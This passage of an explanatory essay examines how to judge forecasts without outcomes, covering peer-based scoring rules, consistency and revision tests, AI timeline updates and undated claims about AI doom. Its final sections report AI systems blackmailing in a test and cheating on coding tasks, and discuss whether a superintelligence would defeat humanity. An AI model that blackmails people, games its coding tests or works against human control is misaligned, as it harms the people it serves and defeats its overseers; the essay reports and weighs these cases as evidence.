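| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
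| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat the random draw. It matched Brier scoring on the first measure and did slightly worse on the second. So people who know they will be compared with a good panel try about as hard, and forecast about as well, as those who know they will be compared with actual outcomes.

The study used questions that would soon resolve, because accuracy can't be measured without answers. It therefore can't show that the method works equally well when no answer is coming. Lehmann adds that participants were predicting superforecasters' forecasts, which they probably expected to be close to the truth. Two groups of equal skill predicting each other's forecasts might behave differently.

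The second study used the method on questions that nobody can fully resolve. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how each of 13 policies would change the 2020 total. After two weeks, the teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020.

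The agreement is weak reassurance, because the teams could read the same published models and news reports. Their forecasts of total deaths, which did resolve, were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by late September. A forecaster who had given the right number for either year would have earned less than one who repeated the median.

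In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

### Correcting for a stand-in's mistakes

Surrogate scoring scores a forecast against a stand-in for the truth, such as another person's yes-or-no answer, and corrects the score for how often the stand-in is wrong (Liu and Chen, 2018, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*).

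Let $e_1$ be the chance that the stand-in is "no" when the true answer is yes, and $e_0$ the chance that it is "yes" when the true answer is no. Let $S_1$ and $S_0$ be the Brier scores that the forecast would earn if the true answer were yes or no. The aim is to find two corrected scores, $C_1$ for when the stand-in is "yes" and $C_0$ for when it is "no", that average out to the correct score whichever answer is true:

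$$(1-e_1)\,C_1 + e_1 C_0 = S_1, \qquad e_0 C_1 + (1-e_0)\,C_0 = S_0.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-e_0$ and the second by $e_1$, then subtracting, removes $C_0$ and gives $C_1$. The same steps with the roles reversed give $C_0$:

$$C_1 = \frac{(1-e_0)S_1 - e_1 S_0}{1-e_0-e_1}, \qquad C_0 = \frac{(1-e_1)S_0 - e_0 S_1}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

Suppose a forecaster says 80%, which gives a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Suppose also that the stand-in is wrong for 20% of true yeses and 10% of true noes. The corrected score is then −0.13 when the stand-in is "yes" and 0.73 when it is "no". If the event happens, the corrected score averages 0.8 × (−0.13) + 0.2 × 0.73, which comes to 0.04, the same as the original Brier score, even though one of the two corrected scores is negative.

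The correction makes scores noisier. In this example, the two possible scores are 0.86 apart, compared with 0.60 for the true scores. If the stand-in were wrong 40% of the time, whether or not the event happened, the gap would be 3.0. At 50%, the stand-in would carry no information and the formula would divide by zero.

Scoring forecasts this way still requires knowing the error rates, which Liu and Chen estimate from how often people say yes, how often two people both say yes to the same question, and how often three do. They also need to know whether yes or no is more often the true answer, because a crowd that always reversed the truth would otherwise produce the same pattern as an honest one.

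The estimate assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If everyone shares the same mistaken view and so gives the same answers, yes to some questions and no to others, the estimated error rate is zero, and no correction is made when it is most needed.

Surrogate scoring is useful when outcomes are scarce for ordinary reasons, such as a limited budget. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, describe a US defence project that wanted forecasts of whether the findings in about 3,000 social-science papers would hold up if others repeated the work. The project could afford to test only about 250 of them, so the researchers chose surrogate scoring as one way to reward forecasts about the rest.

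### Answers that are surprisingly common

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks two questions: what do you think, and how many other people will give each answer? It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The main part of the score for an answer is

$$\log\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{average share that people predicted}},$$

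where the average is a geometric one. The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

Suppose the members of a group each say whether AI will do most office work by 2035 and predict how many of the others will say yes. If 30% say yes when the average prediction was 15%, each yes earns log(30/15), or 0.69. The other 70% say no when the average prediction was 85%, so each no earns log(70/85), or −0.19. The minority scores higher here, so the score does not simply measure agreement. It relies on people treating their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, which leads those who hold an opinion to expect it to be more common than other people expect. People who answer honestly should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common their answer is.

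The method helps a lone dissenter less. If one person in a hundred says yes when the group predicted that 3% would, that person's answer scores −1.1. The method is also meant to reveal honest opinions, so it doesn't protect against a whole group being honestly mistaken.

It also has practical limits. According to Lehmann, it needs a large group and a fixed list of answers, and it assumes everyone started from the same beliefs, which is often false. Most experiments didn't explain the scoring and simply told participants that honesty would pay best. This made people more honest, but it shows only that they believed the claim. Lehmann doesn't yet recommend such methods for practical use, because they are so complex and the evidence for them is limited.

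### Do the scores pick out accurate forecasters?

A payment rule can encourage good forecasts without showing who made the best ones. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) distinguishes rewards that have the right properties in expectation from scores that accurately measure quality after the fact. The first study of reciprocal scoring tested only the incentive, but anyone judging a forecaster needs to know whether the score identifies skill.

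Forecasters who score well against other people's forecasts often prove accurate once the questions resolve. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, computed peer scores for 14 collections of human forecasts. On each question they averaged the answers of only the top-scoring tenth of forecasters, or the top ten people if that was more. These averages were more accurate than the results of four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts. The choice among five peer scores, including proxy and surrogate scoring, made no significant difference.

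In *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, 894 people made forecasts and also predicted other people's. Intersubjective scores measured their skill more efficiently than outcome scores did, which is consistent with the argument about noise. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports a similar result for a score based on how close a person's forecasts were to their peers'. That score identified talented forecasters before any question had resolved. These results are good reasons to use such scores on the kinds of questions that crowds usually answer well.

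*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a quicker way to find skilled forecasters, a one-hour test that combines real forecasting questions with tasks that measure abilities such as Bayesian reasoning and attention to how common things are. Scores explain 75% of the variation in people's accuracy across a wide range of events (a correlation of about 0.87). The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, although a third of superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile. The test is a useful supplement to a peer score because someone with unpopular views about AI can do well on the reasoning tasks without agreeing with anyone. But it measures general skill, which may not extend to events decades away.

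There is almost no evidence about long-range questions. *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (Mandal, Radanović and Parkes, 2020) reports a seven-day experiment with 891 paid online workers and 18 questions, such as whether Bitcoin would rise above $6,500 that week. Daily payments based on other people's forecasts made workers update more often. Forecasts were generally most accurate when workers received ordinary Brier payments, either alone or with daily feedback on their rank by peer score. The researchers inferred that the version with feedback would do best over longer periods, because it also kept people more engaged. Lehmann calls this conjecture "dubious" and notes that the average error in every group was worse than a random guesser's. Results from a week of forecasts about sport and Bitcoin are also very weak evidence about forecasts for 2050.

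### Who understood the other side in the XPT

The XPT's intersubjective results seem to favour the less worried participants. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), drawing on the tournament's report, divides each group into fifths by how well its members predicted other people's forecasts. The table shows the chance that the best and worst fifths gave to human extinction from any cause by 2100.

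| Group | Best at predicting others | Worst at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that the people who best predicted others' forecasts plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best, but still chose lower estimates. If so, the result is some evidence for the lower estimates.

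The same pattern could appear without any difference in understanding. Suppose the typical answer is 5% and everyone assumes others think as they do. A person who says 1% will be wrong about the others by 4 points, and a person who says 30% by 25. Measured in percentage points, the first person looks much better at predicting other people, though both made the same mistake. The participants who did best on the resolved questions were also not consistently less worried. The two measures of skill therefore give different impressions, and neither has been tested against long-run outcomes.

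### The correct dissenter

Suppose a panel gives an event a 10% chance. One forecaster says 8% and another says 30%. Their scores are:

| Scored against | Forecaster who says 8% | Forecaster who says 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's 10% | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| The outcome, if the event happens | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| The outcome, if it doesn't | 0.006 | 0.09 |

The first forecaster scores a hundred times better against the panel, but the second scores better against the outcome if the event happens. On average, the second forecaster earns the better outcome score if the true probability is above 19%, halfway between the two forecasts.

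Suppose there are a hundred such questions about AI, each with a true probability of 30%. The panel says 10% every time because its members all expect progress to be slower than it is. The forecaster who says 30% can expect an average Brier score of 0.21 against the outcomes, compared with 0.26 for the one who says 8%. As more questions resolve, the outcomes will make the better forecaster easier to identify, but scoring against the panel's forecasts will favour the worse one however many questions there are.

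The median superforecaster in the XPT gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematics olympiad. Measured against that forecast, a participant who said 30% would have looked like a poor forecaster until the result came in.

The dissenter may also have a reason to hide the disagreement. In a model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, and submit a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect others to say. A forecaster who believes 30%, expects the panel to say 10%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth would submit 15%. The model predicts honest answers only because it assumes that forecasters' own evidence is also their best guide to what others will say, which is not true of people who know they are in the minority.

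Defenders of intersubjective scoring can reasonably reply that, for a question about 2100, the practical alternative is often to offer no reward for accuracy, and people in the first study did worse without one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends intersubjective scores only as a supplement to outcome scores. It argues that even modest gains in knowledge, limited to the next one to five years, could be very valuable if they helped prevent a catastrophe.

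They can also say that crowds are usually more accurate than most of their members, so most people who disagree with a good crowd are wrong. That is a reason to trust a dissenter less, but the effect of dissent on trust depends on the subject. Suppose a forecaster has a 50% chance of being informed, and that 60% of informed forecasters and 30% of uninformed ones normally land close to the crowd's forecast. Being far from it then multiplies the odds that the forecaster is informed by 0.4/0.7, which lowers the chance from 50% to 36%. But if the crowd shares an error about AI, perhaps only 30% of informed forecasters will land close to its forecast, along with 50% of uninformed ones, many of whom copy it. Being far away then multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.5, which raises the chance from 50% to 58%.

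A proxy score measures how unusual a lone dissenter's forecast is. Whether that should count against the dissenter depends on how well the panel has done on similar questions, which the score doesn't measure.

Asking for two separate answers, as the XPT did, is more informative. The dissenter can say 30% and also predict that the panel will say 10%. Suppose 80% of informed dissenters could make that prediction correctly, but only 40% of uninformed ones could. A correct prediction would then double the odds that the dissenter is informed and raise trust from 36% to 53%. It would show that the dissenter knows what the other forecasters think and disagrees anyway, but the other forecasters could still be right about the event.

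## What do a forecaster's revisions and consistency reveal?

A listener can also check a forecaster's answers against each other, without an outcome or a panel, because some sets of answers can't all be right. For example, the chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. An event also can't be less likely to happen by 2035 than by 2030, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035.

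Conditional forecasts must be consistent too. Suppose Ann, who gives the event a 50% chance of happening within four years, also gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving within two years. If the milestone arrives in time, she gives the event a 70% chance. Her numbers then imply a 42% chance that both happen. The other 8 points must come from the 40% of cases in which the milestone doesn't arrive in time, so she must give the event a 20% chance in those cases. If she says 40% instead, at least one of her numbers is wrong, though the check can't show which.

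### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is consistent if and only if nobody could make a guaranteed profit by betting at the odds it implies. Such a profitable set of bets is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) used the theorem to test AI systems on share prices. In one case, a language model gave a 40.00% chance that a price would fall the next day by up to one standard deviation, a 38.33% chance that it would rise by up to one, and an 81.67% chance that it would do either. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. A trader could buy a bet paying $1 on each of the first two outcomes for 78.33 cents in total, sell a bet paying $1 on the combination for 81.67 cents, and keep 3.34 cents whatever the price did.

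Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar staked. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the rankings by profit and by accuracy agreed closely (a correlation of 0.91). Memorization may explain some of this agreement, because several models had training data that ran past the dates in question, and a model that had memorized the prices would look both accurate and consistent.

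Consistency also depended on how the researchers asked. Irrelevant details in the question could make a model's answers ten times as inconsistent, and adding a news headline about the company also made them less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, like someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

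### Which checks go with accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten kinds of check on forecasts by eight language models. They compared the results with the models' Brier scores on questions from forecasting platforms and questions based on news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means less consistent models were less accurate. The last row gives the same comparison for errors on MMLU, which also featured in the XPT.

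| Measure | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The chances of A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The chances of A with and without B average out to the overall chance of A | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

A second measure of inconsistency gave higher overall correlations, of 0.85 and 0.66. But Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models, and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The exam results, which don't measure consistency, predicted accuracy almost as well as the first overall measure did.

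The checks also differ in how easily an ignorant forecaster can pass them. Someone who answers 50% to everything will pass the check that the chances of A and not-A add up to 100%, but will fail the check in the top row, because half of a half is a quarter, not a half. That may be one reason the top-row check was the best guide to accuracy.

Consistency may be more a by-product of forecasting skill than a cause of it. Paleka and colleagues adjusted the answers of a small model, GPT-4o mini, to remove particular contradictions. The adjusted answers did better on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster who knows the checks can likewise change the numbers to pass them without learning anything. There is also some evidence that training for accuracy improves consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a model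 trained on the outcomes of forecasts became more consistent.

Failing an easy check is more informative than passing it. If 90% of informed forecasters and 60% of uninformed ones would pass, a pass raises a listener's confidence that the forecaster is informed from 50% to 60%, while a failure lowers it from 50% to 20%.

These experiments tested language models, and people may differ. The success of the Forecasting Proficiency Test suggests that careful reasoning about probability helps people too, but the test's overall score doesn't separate that skill from others. The results also don't cover long-range questions, since all the events resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether consistency still correlates with accuracy over a few years.

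### Why revisions should be unpredictable

Forecasts must also be consistent over time. If Ann says 50% today but expects to say 60% next month, she believes the coming evidence will favour the event, so she should say 60% now. A rational forecaster's present forecast equals the average of the forecasts they might make later, weighted by how likely each is. If Ann instead sees a 60% chance of moving to 70% and a 40% chance of moving to 20%, her forecast today should be 50%.

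A forecast can still be more likely to fall than to rise. Ben gives the event a 13% chance within four years. He is 97% sure that the first year will pass without it, in which case his forecast for the same deadline should fall to 10%. The other 3% of the time, the event happens and his forecast rises to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two forecasts average about 13%. So a forecast that falls a little every year may be rational.

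A median date doesn't have to follow the rule. Ben's median date stays twenty years away as long as the event hasn't happened, and he can predict this. To check whether someone's revisions make sense, a listener should therefore ask for the probability that the event will happen by a fixed date, and track that.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applies the rule to fears about AI, arguing that people who expect to worry more once they see advanced AI up close should worry accordingly now. The same reasoning casts some doubt on the AI Impacts surveys, in which the median date for human-level AI moved earlier three times in a row, from 2061 to 2042. If the researchers surveyed could have foreseen that direction, they should have moved their forecasts further at first. But three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time if each were equally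 likely to go either way, and different people answered each survey.

### How much movement is too much

The unpredictability of revisions also limits their size. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this into a test that needs no knowledge of what evidence the forecaster saw. They measure movement by squaring each change in a forecast and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

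$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = E\left[p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\right].$$

In other words, people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to an answer.

The proof takes one line. When a forecast changes from $p$ to $p'$, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

$$(p'-p)^2 - \left[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\right] = (2p-1)(p-p').$$

For a rational forecaster, the average of $p'$ is $p$, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive whenever a forecast moves towards 50% from either side, so too much movement means that the forecaster moves towards 50% more than a rational one would.

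Suppose a forecaster says 50%, then 70%, 40% and 60%. The squared changes add up to 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.17. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), has fallen by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. The forecaster has moved 17 times as much as that fall would justify on average.

This is only weak evidence against the forecaster, because the two quantities need to match only on average. Strong news may have favored one side and then the other. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% should expect total movement of 0.25 by the time the question resolves, but will sometimes have much more. Augenblick and Rabin proved that the total will exceed 2.69 no more than 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is about 1.31. A total of 0.17 is well below both limits.

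Too little movement on one question is even harder to interpret. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, so a rational forecast can rise gradually to 100% with almost no movement by this measure.

Luck averages out over many questions. Over 200 independent questions that all start at 50%, a rational forecaster's total movement should average 50 and fall between about 15 and 85 at least 95% of the time. Movement of 0.5 on a single question is unremarkable, but a forecaster who averages that much over all 200 has a total of 100 and fails the test.

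Augenblick and Rabin applied a more sensitive version of the test to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than their falling uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half, so the test seems to have detected a lasting habit.

Passing the test doesn't show that a forecaster is informed, since someone who misses half the news but responds sensibly to the rest will pass. The test also doesn't work on a series of expected dates alone, because dates lack the bounds of 0 and 100% that limit how far a probability can swing. Augenblick and Rabin showed that any series of expected values, however erratic, could be almost certain to occur under some pattern of evidence. To judge such a series, the listener would also need to know how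 uncertain the forecaster was each time.

### Small, frequent changes

How often and how much a forecaster revises can also be a direct sign of skill. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the Good Judgment Project. They focused on 515 people who worked alone and had changed their forecasts on at least ten questions. These people averaged two forecasts per question and 20 percentage points per change, while superforecasters working in teams averaged about five forecasts per question and 11 points per change.

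Atanasov and colleagues measured how often and how much people revised their forecasts on one set of questions, and how accurate they were on another. The table splits people at the median for frequency and for size of revision. Its Brier scores are half the published ones, to match the scale used so far.

| Typical changes | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.146 |
| Large and frequent | 0.187 |
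| Small and infrequent | 0.197 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.216 |

Revising in small steps and revising often seem to reflect different strengths. People who made small changes were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. People who made frequent changes started out no more accurate than others but were much more accurate by the end. They also clicked on more news links and knew more about politics. Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

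A track record is still a better guide than revisions. Forecasters' accuracy on one set of questions correlated at 0.75 with their accuracy on another. The size of their revisions correlated with accuracy at about 0.45, and the frequency at about 0.32.

Copying the habit of making small revisions wouldn't help. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with each change 30% smaller, the scores got up to 4% worse. Most people would have done slightly better with larger changes. This can be consistent with the finding that forecasters move too much, because people may overreact to individual news stories and still revise too little given the evidence as a whole.

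A forecaster could also adjust a number by one point every week to look skilled. Nobody in the tournament had a reason to do this, since the organisers ranked people only on accuracy, but a pundit who knows that listeners admire small changes has one.

The pattern probably does not carry over to questions open for decades. Half of the tournament's questions lasted no more than 81 days. If a forecast starts at 50% and information arrives evenly, the movement formula implies a typical monthly change of about 29 points on a question that resolves in three months, but only about 3 points on one that resolves in twenty years. Almost all forecasters, skilled or not, should make small changes on the longer question, so small changes are weaker evidence of skill there.

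Forecasters who made small changes to their forecasts were clearly more accurate on the 73% of the tournament's questions where timing mattered and the status quo held. On the rest, the estimated effect was only a third as large, and Atanasov and colleagues couldn't distinguish it from zero, partly because fewer people had answered enough of those questions. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use the size of revisions to judge forecasts of a major change such as the arrival of AGI.

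The researchers also warn that their results may not apply in fields where large shifts are common, such as drug trials, in which a few announcements provide most of the information. AI may be such a field, since a single new system can show that something is possible years earlier than most people expected.

### Revised dates for AI

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts for the automated coder earlier by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Productivity, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*, 2026).

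This revision looks reasonable as a change in probability, though it may sound large for one quarter. Late 2029 was about four years away when Kokotajlo made the first forecast. If he expected the same risk every year, he raised the chance of the milestone arriving by mid-2028 from about 35% to 50%. The movement is about 0.02. From 35%, a rational forecaster should expect total movement of 0.23 before the question resolves, so this revision accounted for about a tenth of the expected total, in about a tenth of the time. On the same assumption, Lifland's chance for mid-2030 rose only from about 41% to 50%, because the same shift of a year and a half is a smaller share of a longer wait.

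Both forecasters had previously moved their timelines later. On AXRP, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline, with a superhuman coder in March 2027, was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median was 2030. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* noted that both men's timelines now lay between their original ones and those from the end of 2025. Moving later and then partway back adds to movement without reducing uncertainty much. But one reversal each is far too little to show that they overreact, and the switch from a superhuman coder to an automated coder may explain part of the change.

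AI Futures Project opens its April post by reminding readers that it had promised to update "in both directions", as a rational forecaster should expect to. In its next update, the group moved its dates only slightly earlier and said it felt somewhat more confident because its evidence and modelling had improved.

When a reader asked AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive, the group replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that uncertainty could easily rise, especially if the milestone came to seem further away. This is consistent with Augenblick and Rabin's result, which requires only that uncertainty fall on average.

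### Learning or moving the goalposts

A revision can show that a forecaster is learning, or it can be a way to avoid admitting a mistake. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes two excuses forecasters make when a predicted event doesn't happen. They say that it almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Either claim may be true. But a forecaster who counts near misses as partial successes should also count narrow successes as partial failures, which few people do unprompted.

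The reason for a revision is most convincing if the forecaster gave it in advance. Ann said the milestone would raise her forecast to 70% and its absence would lower it to 20%. If the milestone arrives and she raises her forecast to 70%, she has done what she promised. If she stays at 50%, she should be able to name bad news that cancelled out the good, or admit that she didn't mean the 70%.

A reason given only afterwards can still be useful if other people can check it. The first reason *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists is a switch to a newer version of METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Anyone can look up both versions and judge whether the change justifies moving the predicted date.

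Forecasters sometimes revise their predictions without new evidence. In the discussion on LessWrong, another commenter reported moving to slightly later dates after thinking more carefully, and added, "My views aren't that stable on reflection". Correcting a mistake is better than keeping it, but this honest admission suggests that more reflection could move the dates again, so a listener shouldn't put much weight on the exact year.

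Refusing to revise can also hurt a forecaster's reputation. Suppose a clear surprise would lead 80% of informed forecasters to change their numbers, but only 50% of uninformed ones. If a forecaster doesn't change theirs, the probability that they are informed should fall from, say, 50% to 29%.

The listener should also check whether the definition has changed, as when Amodei shifted from "the code" to lines of code at "some places". A new definition can be an improvement. The automated coder may be one, since a company could actually face the choice between AI and its human programmers. The forecaster should then also give a date for the old milestone, so that listeners can see how much of the change in the forecast comes from the wording.

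Finally, a forecaster should keep the old forecast on record. In January 2026, after news reports misdescribed its revised dates, AI Futures Project published its past and current medians together, according to Longterm Wiki. Readers can therefore judge both the old and new forecasts when they come due. A forecaster who deletes the old date and says only that the event will happen eventually has replaced a forecast like Ann's with one like Cy's.

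## How should AI experts who give no dates be judged?

Like Cy's, two of the best-known claims about AI have no date. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made one of them in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say everyone on Earth will die if someone builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted by the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped. They don't say when or whether anyone will build one.

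Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun claim that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus writes that language models make things up, reason and plan badly, cope poorly with unfamiliar circumstances and lack stable models of the world. He says nobody has a principled solution to these problems, only the hope that more data will help. He doesn't deny that true AGI will arrive, and says it might take ten to twenty years.

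These two claims can both be true. If Marcus is right, language models will never become the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, but some other method might produce it, and it might kill everyone. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence against the other.

Both claims could be proved false. If someone built a superintelligence with present methods and people were still alive decades later, Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong. If a language model could do all the intellectual work that people do, Marcus and LeCun would be wrong. But the first test would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build the system. Defenders of either claim could also redefine one of its terms afterwards. If people survived, they could say that the builders had moved beyond "current techniques", and if AGI arrived, they could say that the system was more than a language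 model. Before the result is known, a listener should ask what these terms cover.

### The ice cube in hot water

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, explains why the book's authors give no date. When the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he couldn't have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. People who do give dates for AI have changed them a lot. Between 2021 and 2023, Metaculus's estimate for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033.

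The best defence of undated claims is that an end state can be easier to predict than the path to it. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes an example from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Everyone knows the ice will melt, although nobody can work out where each molecule will be in ten minutes. The book calls such predictions "easy calls". Another is that Stockfish, a strong chess program, will beat any human player, even though nobody can say which moves it will play (AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025)).

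The reasoning is sound, and we can write it as a sum over all the routes that events might take:

$$P(\text{end state}) = \sum_i P(\text{route } i)\,P(\text{end state} \mid \text{route } i).$$

Suppose there are a hundred equally likely routes and 99 of them lead to the same place. A forecaster who predicts that place has a 99% chance of being right, even though any guess about the route would probably be wrong.

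We can be sure the ice will melt because, by a well-tested law of physics, heat flows from hot water to cold ice, and because people have watched ice melt many times. Yudkowsky and Soares also give the prediction a deadline of ten minutes. So the example shows that one can predict an outcome without knowing the details, but not that one can do it without any idea of the timing.

The claim about superintelligence has two main parts, and the first is more secure than the second. The first is that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. This is fairly close to the chess example, because "superintelligence" partly means being better at finding winning plans. The second is that its goals would be incompatible with our survival. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", because so few of the many possible preferences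 are compatible with human survival.

Counting possibilities works for lottery tickets because every ticket has the same chance, but nobody has shown that training gives every set of preferences the same chance. Suppose only one of a million possible sets of preferences is safe. If training makes the safe one 100,000 times as likely as each of the others, the chance of getting it is about 9%. If training makes it ten million times as likely, the chance is about 91%. The conclusion depends almost entirely on how strongly training favours what the trainers want, which we can't learn by counting possibilities.

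Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, using the example of a colleague who brings cookies to the office. The colleague might be generous or might be trying to poison everyone. Nobody should suspect the colleague of murder just because most of the possible motives for sharing cookies are arguably not generous.

Past cases are also scarce, since nobody has built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with a single case, evolution. It favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants make sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only an animal's genes, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like a child learning the values of the surrounding culture.

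Quirk is convinced that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but less convinced that it would choose to. Someone who gave the first claim 95% and the second 50% would put the chance of disaster at about 48%, which is terrifying but far less certain than ice melting. The book itself gives an example of an easy call that failed. In 1972 anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović would die when her plane crashed, but she survived.

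Marcus's claim is also less certain than the one in the ice example. He gives a theoretical reason, which he traces to his 1998 analysis of an early type of neural network, and a precedent in self-driving cars, which could get around Menlo Park a decade ago but had yet to drive through a Buffalo winter. The reason may not hold for networks that are built and trained very differently, and slow progress doesn't imply a permanent limit. There are also precedents against his claim. In 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine was one to ten million years away, about two months before the Wright brothers flew.

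### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the argument, since they work at the AI company Mechanize and open their essay by saying that critics accuse them of destroying the world. But their main complaint deserves an answer. They ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about AI weaker than a superintelligence, and say that if it predicts nothing, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee that AI with today's command of language would be so easy to make friendly, and then claimed that their theory had allowed for this.

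The essay also says that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, as the theory "would most naturally predict". These two criticisms don't fit together well. The absence of such plots counts against the theory only if the theory predicts them, in which case it is falsifiable and so far doing badly.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour tells us little about a chatbot's real motives, because its makers trained it until it behaved that way. This is a fair use of the likelihood ratio, since a chatbot would sound friendly whether its motives were strange or good. But if catching an AI system in a murderous plot would make someone more confident that AI systems have dangerous motives, then not catching one must make them at least slightly less confident. Suppose the chance of catching a plot in a given year is 10% if AI systems have dangerous motives and 1%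 if they don't. A discovery would multiply the odds of dangerous motives by 10, while a year without one would multiply them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. One such year is weak evidence against dangerous motives, but the evidence adds up over several years.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems in their book's online appendix. They list six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler". They say one should expect this behaviour if AI systems have "alien drives", but not if it is easy to make them nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that everything on the list is recognisably human, since people blackmail and cheat too.

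Both sides may be right, because each is comparing alien drives with a different alternative. Suppose the behaviour on the list had an 80% chance of appearing if AI systems have alien drives, 80% if they have human ones, and 20% if niceness is easy to train. Seeing that behaviour would multiply the odds of alien drives over easy niceness by four, but leave the odds of alien over human drives unchanged. Whether the drives are alien or human also matters less than it seems, because, as some readers have pointed out, a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness could be just as dangerous.

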